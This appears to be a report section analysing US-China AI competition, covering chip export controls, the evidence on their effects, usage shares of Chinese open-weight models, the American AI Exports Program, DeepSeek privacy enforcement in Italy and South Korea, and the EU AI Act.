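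The evidence comes from forks, which are copies GitHub users make of other people's projects. The researchers counted weekly forks for five weeks before and after each of four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Projects related to language models each gained 0.143 forks a week in the series associated with China and 0.012 in the American series. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited computing power.

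GitHub doesn't record where most of its users are, so the study infers their location from the time of day, assigning forks up to hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub's public records use Universal Time. If the study does too, its "Chinese" series covers 18 hours a day, including the whole European working day and most of the American evening. If forks were spread evenly over the day, a worldwide increase would look three times as large in the Chinese series as in the American one. The reported difference is about twelvefold, so the uneven split probably doesn't explain all of it, but it makes the size of the Chinese response very uncertain.

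The timing of the controls causes other problems. The week before the October 2022 controls was a national holiday in China, when programmers probably forked fewer projects, so some increase afterwards would be normal. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, and that release alone could have increased interest in language models. The researchers also made a second comparison that subtracts the change in projects unrelated to language models, which should remove the effect of the holiday but not of V3's release.

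The study also looked at research that saves computing power, such as methods for compressing models or fine-tuning only a small part of them. After the 2022 controls, the number of Chinese papers on several of these topics grew relative to the American number. This fits the idea that scarcity encourages efficiency. But the researchers compared counts of author contributions, and Chinese AI output was growing quickly overall. The evidence would be more convincing if these topics had also taken up a larger share of Chinese AI research, or had grown faster than topics that save no computing power.

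Jin and colleagues describe their results as associations. They also show that Chinese policy encouraged open and collaborative innovation as early as 2015, and that both governments supported open-source AI before the main chip controls. The controls may have strengthened an interest in open models that China already had.

Open models offer an advantage to a country short of chips. A company that sells a hosted model needs enough computing power for all its customers, whereas users of an open-weight model supply their own. Users can also improve the model. The study found that, among 1,981 American and Chinese models on a public leaderboard, the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the official releases, especially among small models. Selection explains some of this, because the best of several hundred attempts will often beat the original partly by luck, or because its maker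 trained it for the test.

### How many people use Chinese models

Published figures for the use of Chinese models differ widely, mainly because they measure different things. The American research organisation RAND used website visits to estimate that Chinese models' share of worldwide use rose from about 3 percent to 13 percent in the two months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The marketplace OpenRouter counts tokens. Its 2025 study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open-weight models accounted for as little as 1.2 percent of weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025, averaging about 13 percent over the year.

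| What was counted | Chinese share | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Website visits (RAND) | About 13 percent, two months after R1 | Phone apps, API use, private copies |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | About 13 percent on average in 2025, nearly 30 percent at its peak | Customers who buy directly from a developer, private copies |
| Downloads from the leading open-model website | 41 percent in the year before the House report | Closed models, and whether anyone used the copy |
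| Mentions in US patents (Jin and colleagues) | Almost none | Recent inventions, and models that the inventor didn't name |

The two 13 percent figures match by coincidence. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as one visit and perhaps a thousand tokens, while a programming tool can use millions of tokens in an afternoon without anyone visiting a website. RAND's figure also covers a period when many people were trying DeepSeek out of curiosity, and some may not have come back.

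OpenRouter is a poor sample of the whole market, partly because its customers probably care more about price than most. A bank with a large OpenAI or Anthropic contract normally sends its requests straight to the developer, so they don't appear in OpenRouter's figures, which makes Chinese models look more popular than they are. But the figures also omit most users inside China and companies such as Airbnb, which runs Qwen through other American providers. Those omissions make Chinese models look less popular, and nobody knows which error is larger.

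Models with a large share of tokens can also have a small share of revenue. If Chinese models process 30 percent of tokens at $1 per million and American models process the rest at $10, the Chinese models earn only about 4 percent of the revenue. Real price differences can be larger. According to Commey, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that a simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices. Chinese models can therefore lead on OpenRouter, as they did in October 2026, while Anthropic and OpenAI dominate sales to American businesses.

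The patent figure is the hardest to interpret. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies mention Chinese models in their papers, while American patents name Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek. They suspect that lawyers prefer not to disclose the use of a Chinese model, which is plausible. US patent applications also normally stay secret for 18 months, so most of those that named DeepSeek R1 could not have been published before the second half of 2026. The delay is a weaker explanation for Qwen, which Alibaba first released in 2023.

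None of these figures shows whether the chip controls worked. People may choose a Chinese model because it is cheap and they can modify it, even if it is months behind the best American one.

### Did the controls slow China or redirect it?

One view is that the controls slowed Chinese AI by limiting its computing power. If so, we would expect the largest Chinese training runs to be much smaller than the largest American ones, new restrictions to delay Chinese models, and Chinese developers to buy foreign chips whenever they can. The other view is that the controls pushed China towards efficient open models and its own chips. If so, Chinese developers should need less computing power than unrestricted foreign developers to get the same results, and Huawei's chips should gradually take over both training models and running them.

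Both views can be true, because a developer with few chips may become very efficient and still progress more slowly than it would have with plenty. Supporters of the second view therefore need to show that Chinese developers' gains in efficiency, which foreign competitors can often copy from published papers, made up for the lost computing power.

The gap between American and Chinese models might have narrowed faster without the controls, so its narrowing doesn't show that they failed, though people often argue that it does. Controls also take time to have an effect. Companies stockpile chips before a rule begins, and H800s that DeepSeek bought legally in 2023 could still train models years later.

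There is a further problem with measuring the gap in months. Suppose the leader always has R times as much computing power as the follower, and both have the same methods. Let G be the factor by which effective computing power, meaning more chips combined with better methods, grows each year. The follower reaches the leader's level after

lag in years = log R / log G

With invented values of 10 for R and 6 for G, the lag is about 15 months. If progress speeds up and G rises to 12, the lag falls to about 11 months, although the follower is still at a tenfold disadvantage. Without controls, R might have been 2, and the lag at the same G would be about three months. In this example, faster progress shortens the lag by about four months, even though the controls still add about eight.

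The same formula suggests that chips are only part of the explanation for China's progress. If G is 12, a seven-month lag corresponds to about a fourfold disadvantage in computing power, much less than the gap between Huawei's output and Nvidia's. Smuggled chips, rented chips, distillation or better methods could account for some of the difference. G is a guess, though, and a lower value would make the difference larger.

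There is currently better evidence that the controls reduced China's computing power than that they made it more efficient. Chinese companies have gone to great trouble to get Nvidia's chips, and reports of delayed models began soon after the United States tightened the rules on data centres abroad. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months. Better American defences against distillation may also have contributed to the delays. The theory that scarcity led China to open models is harder to support. Meta in the United States and Mistral in France have also published efficient open-weight models without facing chip controls. Companies that are behind may publish their weights simply to win users from the leaders.

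Better data could separate these explanations. The most useful data would show how much computing power each major Chinese model used and which type of chip supplied it, but developers publish this less and less often. Comparing the price of renting an H100 in China with the price elsewhere would show how scarce chips are. The November rule also provides a natural test. If computing power limits Chinese labs, then after 17 February 2027 those that relied on rented foreign chips should fall behind those that train on chips in China. Better defences against distillation should affect both groups, so a difference between them would be hard to attribute to distillation.

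The official purpose of the controls is to hold back China's military, and even good data on commercial models would not show whether they have done so. The controls could slow DeepSeek considerably but barely affect the military. The military may need only modest computing power for its most important uses, and the government can give it priority over companies that make chatbots.

### When withholding a model buys time

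If chip controls delay Chinese models, they also affect how much the United States gains by withholding its own models. Foreigners who can't use a restricted American model, as happened with Fable and Mythos in June 2026, may wait for a comparable Chinese one. Commey uses a mathematical model to examine whom such a restriction delays.

The model has three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies, opportunistic attackers, and defenders such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software. A developer already has an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and chooses among four policies. It can control access permanently, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them with almost none. Sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards, but some opportunistic attackers can't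 or don't bother.

When access to a model is controlled, adversaries and defenders each look for a substitute by stealing or distilling the model, building their own, or using a foreign one. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant rate of λ per year, so the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt).

The illustrative annual rates of finding a substitute are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, adversaries have a 39 percent chance of still lacking a substitute and defenders have a 50 percent chance, so restriction delays defenders more. The main condition is that adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. When it holds, restricting a model gives adversaries an advantage in access. If the rates were 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, the chances after a year would be 82 and 22 percent, and publishing the model would help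 adversaries nearly four times as much as it would help defenders.

Even when the condition holds, publication isn't necessarily better. It can't be undone, and it gives the capability to opportunistic attackers, who may have had no substitute. An attacker may also do more harm with a given capability than a defender can prevent with it. All else equal, publication becomes more attractive the faster adversaries find substitutes. In the simplest version of the model, there can be a rate of substitution above which publishing is better than control, but if opportunistic misuse is bad enough, no such rate exists.

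With the illustrative values, the best policy was a head start of 1.72 years for selected defenders, narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. Controlled access came third and publication with minimal safeguards last. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, a head start in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and publication with minimal safeguards in 6.8 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that each policy is right. With wider ranges, controlled access was best almost as often as publication with safeguards.

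A head start from export controls helps only if defenders deploy their protections before adversaries find a substitute, so its length matters less than how quickly defenders act. If defenders deploy protections at a rate of 2.5 per year and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year, a head start of 1.72 years gives defenders about a 72 percent chance of acting first. If the rates are 0.5 per year for defenders and 4 per year for adversaries, even an unlimited head start gives defenders only a one-in-nine chance.

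The model fits Chinese open-weight releases imperfectly. It assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but when Moonshot published Kimi K3, everyone could download it on the same day. However, Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, which a state agency can afford but a volunteer usually can't. Such a release could therefore help adversaries first, even though everyone gets the files at the same time.

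If the November rule delays the next Chinese models, an American developer that withholds a dangerous capability will have more time before Chinese models match it. Defenders who rely on Chinese open models will also wait longer for that capability, unless American developers give them access in the meantime.

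## The contest for other countries' markets and rules

Most countries have no leading AI developer, so their governments and companies get the strongest models from the United States or China. The US government promotes complete systems from American companies and helps buyers finance them. Chinese developers mostly give away model weights that anyone can run. Both governments also try to influence the rules in these countries, many of which have laws that apply to American and Chinese suppliers alike.

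### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the AI export program by executive order in July 2025. One of its aims, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies*, is to reduce global reliance on systems from adversarial nations. In April 2026 the Commerce Department invited consortia of companies to propose "full-stack" packages for sale abroad.

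The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* describes five layers in a full-stack package: data centres and chips, tools for preparing data, models, security measures, and finished applications, such as hospital software. A consortium must offer all five, but a buyer doesn't have to take them all.

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the conditions for export packages. Hardware normally meets the American content test if at least 51 percent of its value comes from the United States. A model's owner must be at least 51 percent American, although an American company may instead adapt and support an open-weight model from a country such as France. The Commerce Department will not approve any package that contains an open-weight model from a Chinese developer.

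The ban on Chinese weights is stricter than the rule for hardware. Chinese companies can't be members or subcontractors, but a consortium can apparently use Chinese products in the hardware layer as long as it discloses them. The aim of reducing dependence on China explains the ban better than security does, because an American company could test and protect Qwen as it would a French model. The ban also does little to stop a foreign ministry from buying an American package and then downloading Qwen onto the same servers, unless its contract or the chips' export licence forbids that.

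Approved consortia can get help from American diplomats, faster reviews of export licences, and referrals for government loans and guarantees, but the call for proposals does not commit the government to providing any of these.

Companies had submitted 78 applications when the first round closed on 30 June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). A Commerce official cited in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) said this was three times the number expected. On 16 November the department approved 33 consortia. Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counts 19 lead companies, including Microsoft and IBM, and notes that selection doesn't bring an export contract. A second route opened on 30 November for groups that form around a particular deal and supply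 only the layers it needs.

The AI Exports Program may mostly help with sales that would have happened anyway. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns against using it to approve deals that industry would pursue regardless. Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 consortia, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). The program would add more if it won over buyers who were about to choose a Chinese supplier, and the call for proposals favours markets where that could happen.

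Separate chip deals already involve far more money. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a November agreement to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips. A year earlier, the department had approved exports equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for two companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The UAE had accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over a decade.

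Those figures come from Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), which argues that the United States is moving towards a global licensing system run from Washington. It relies partly on a draft chip rule that the administration withdrew in March 2026. Fudan is a Chinese state university, but Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, also worried that the draft was meant to give Washington leverage over allies. The argument fits large chip buyers such as the UAE well, but it is much weaker for a ministry that only wants a chatbot.

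On the day Commerce approved the consortia, it also filed its new chip rule, which includes the licence requirement for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. These five governments therefore received both a sales offer and a threat from the department. According to BIS, countries that tolerate evasion of the rule could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

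### Warnings abroad and pressure on allies' rules

In an April 2026 cable, the State Department told diplomats around the world to raise the distillation of American models with foreign officials. *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn, says the aim was to warn of the risks of using distilled models and to prepare for possible further action.

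Foreign governments have little reason of their own to punish the copying of an American product, so the cable also argued that distilled models are worse. It claimed that they match the originals only on selected benchmarks and that the copying deliberately strips out security protections. CAISI's results partly support the first claim, since DeepSeek V4 Pro did better on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen. The second claim is doubtful in general. A model trained on another's answers may lack its safeguards without anyone having removed them, and when CAISI later tried known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, the model resisted all of them. Fudan University describes the cable as extending American domestic policy into diplomacy.

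Washington has also pressed allies to change their rules. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. That December, the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU did not change course, and named the French AI developer Mistral as a possible target. If these threats were carried out, chip exports and market access would depend partly on a country's privacy and competition laws.

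The State Department has built a group of partner countries called Pax Silica to secure supplies of chips and other AI goods. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed its declaration on AI in June 2026. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, called digital sovereignty (the effort to build AI infrastructure at home) "backward and counterproductive". In August the department added a program to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

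### China's open models, governance plan and standards

Emily Weinstein of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission told Axios that China was repeating its Huawei strategy by offering AI models, often with the infrastructure to run them, free or at much lower cost. The comparison works best when a country buys the infrastructure too. A telephone company that uses Huawei equipment depends on Huawei for parts and engineers, whereas a copy of Alibaba's Qwen model can run without Alibaba's help.

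Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump signed the export order. Its 13 points include support for open-source communities, help for developing countries with computing and training, and a central role for the United Nations. Li also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. The plan is not binding, and its call for open exchange is hard to reconcile with a registration system that gives foreign developers almost no way into China's consumer market. But free model weights and training are still valuable to governments that can't afford an American package.

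The plan also calls for common technical standards through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). These standards are voluntary, but under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers, members must base their compulsory rules on international standards where suitable ones exist. A company whose testing method becomes the international standard may therefore already comply with new laws in dozens of countries. The ITU's members are governments, so China can gather votes there from countries it has helped. National standards bodies vote in ISO and the IEC, where American companies have long been influential.

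The United States relies more on its products to spread its standards. When the Commerce Department assesses an export package, it considers whether the security measures follow NIST's frameworks or comparable ones. A ministry that buys the package may then write the same requirements into its next tender.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

Privacy regulators began questioning DeepSeek within weeks of its app becoming popular. On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Two days later the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, although many people could still reach the website.

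South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission also began by questioning DeepSeek, but there the company appointed a local representative and admitted that it had partly neglected Korean law. In mid-February DeepSeek suspended new downloads, though existing users kept access. In April the commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without consent. Some of the data, including the text of prompts, went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance.

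| | Italy | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Breach found | Failure to cooperate; inadequate information and legal basis for handling data, including storage in China (preliminary findings) | Transfers abroad without consent or proper notice, including prompts |
| Remedy demanded | Stop processing Italian users' data at once | Delete the transferred prompts, put transfers on a legal footing, publish a policy in Korean |
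| Could the service return? | No end date, and no sign that the Garante has lifted the order | Yes; downloads resumed on 28 April 2025 |

DeepSeek's conduct probably explains most of the difference. It disputed the authority of the Italian regulator, the Garante, but corrected its practices in South Korea, where the app returned in about ten weeks. The Garante had treated an American company in much the same way when it blocked ChatGPT in March 2023. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after giving users more information and a way to object to the use of their data.

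Neither regulator tried to stop people from running DeepSeek's weights on their own servers, so both actions were narrower than the US federal purchasing bans.

### What the EU AI Act requires of each side

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models, wherever their developers are based. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. GLM-5.2's licence should qualify, but the newer Chinese licences with special terms for large users probably don't.

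Models that pose a "systemic risk" have no such exemption. Their developers must also test them against attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Act presumes a systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A common estimate multiplies a model's active parameters (the numbers it uses for each token) by the training tokens and by six. For DeepSeek V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives

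6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

V3 was therefore at about a third of the threshold, while outside estimates put OpenAI's older GPT-4 at roughly twice it. A neutral limit on computing thus fell more heavily on American developers. However, newer Chinese models may well exceed the limit, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous.

The leading American developers have mostly cooperated. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the European Commission's voluntary code of practice in 2025, which gives them a simpler way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. The first published list of signatories included no Chinese companies, but developers can comply with the law without signing.

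Some American and Chinese developers have tried to keep certain models out of Europe. Meta's licence for Llama 4 gave companies based in the EU no rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The Chinese company Tencent excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from the licence for some of its Hunyuan models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that puts such a model into a product for Europe anyway can become responsible for it as the provider.

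The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a Chinese developer that only publishes weights ignored the Act, the Commission would probably have to act through European hosts.

EU countries must also adopt new product liability rules by 9 December 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser list these rules among Europe's main AI measures. Under them, a company that sells a Qwen-based product in Europe could have to pay for harm caused by a defect in the product, and the victim would not have to prove negligence. The White House considered a similar liability for hosts in 2025, but the EU rules apply regardless of the model's origin.

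### Do allies' rules help China?

ITIF argues that rules in Europe and other allied countries weaken American developers and leave room for Chinese ones. ITIF receives money from large American technology companies, some of which have paid the fines it criticizes, so its position matches its funders' interests. This funding is a reason to check its figures, though they could still be right.

ITIF says American companies paid 83 percent of all fines under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, while supplying only 10 percent of the EU's imports of information and communications services. The comparison is misleading because American companies hold a great deal of Europeans' personal data, and many serve Europe through Irish subsidiaries, whose sales within the EU don't count as imports. ITIF also objects that the Digital Markets Act covers five American companies and only one Chinese service. But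 the act applies to the largest platforms, most of which are American, and it covers the Dutch company Booking too.

Regulators also enforce these laws against Chinese companies. In May 2025, the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mainly for illegally transferring Europeans' data to China. Italy, acting under a privacy law that applies to everyone, issued a harsher order against DeepSeek than South Korea did.

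ITIF says Chinese firms are growing aggressively where American firms face the heaviest rules, but this conflicts with the RAND study it cites, which found the largest gains in developing countries. Price is a simpler explanation for those gains.

A better version of ITIF's argument is that neutral rules may steer some European buyers towards Chinese models, because the rules are easier on open-weight models and the best of those are Chinese. Privacy law makes American and Chinese hosted services harder to offer, but it has little effect on a foreign developer whose weights a local company runs. The AI Act also exempts some open models from paperwork. American developers could gain the same advantage by releasing strong open-weight models. A change in EU law that favoured hosted American models would disadvantage Mistral's open models as well as Chinese ones.

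### Reactions to the June 2026 order

The American order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline gave other suppliers an easy selling point. The next day Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and promised "borderless" access. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

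Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. The order may have affected when the models were released and what was claimed about them, but it is unlikely to have prompted their development. Zhipu must have spent months building GLM-5.2, and a city government could hardly have chosen, trained and released a model in two days.

Singapore's national model and the UAE's K2 Think were both built on Qwen. They appeared in 2025, too early for the order to have caused them, and they show that governments friendly to Washington already found Chinese model weights useful when American models were freely available.

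Some of the business reaction had other causes. Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, reports that Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase cut off their Hong Kong staff from Anthropic's models based on a strict reading of Anthropic's own terms. Goldman did so in April, two months before the order.

Governments mostly responded with statements. The EU stressed digital sovereignty, and a UAE official told Axios that it was "too early to tell" how such decisions would affect the spread of American technology. Khan expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open weights, at least at the margin. Washington took the worry seriously enough to send diplomats talking points against the idea of an American "kill switch", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*. Yet the 35 countries signed the Pax Silica declaration less than two weeks after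 the shutdown. Signing required little of them, so it is weak evidence of trust. Speeches about sovereignty are also weak evidence that governments will change suppliers.

There is even less evidence that use has actually changed. Graylin and Rosenwasser say Chinese open-weight models had grown to roughly 61 percent of use among the top models on OpenRouter in 2026. Most of that growth probably came before the order, and GLM-5.2 was released the day after it, so the effects of the order and the release are hard to separate. Programmers can switch models in an afternoon, so their use should have changed first, while government contracts may take years to come up for renewal. No published figures for programmers or governments appear to compare the months before 12 June with the months after.
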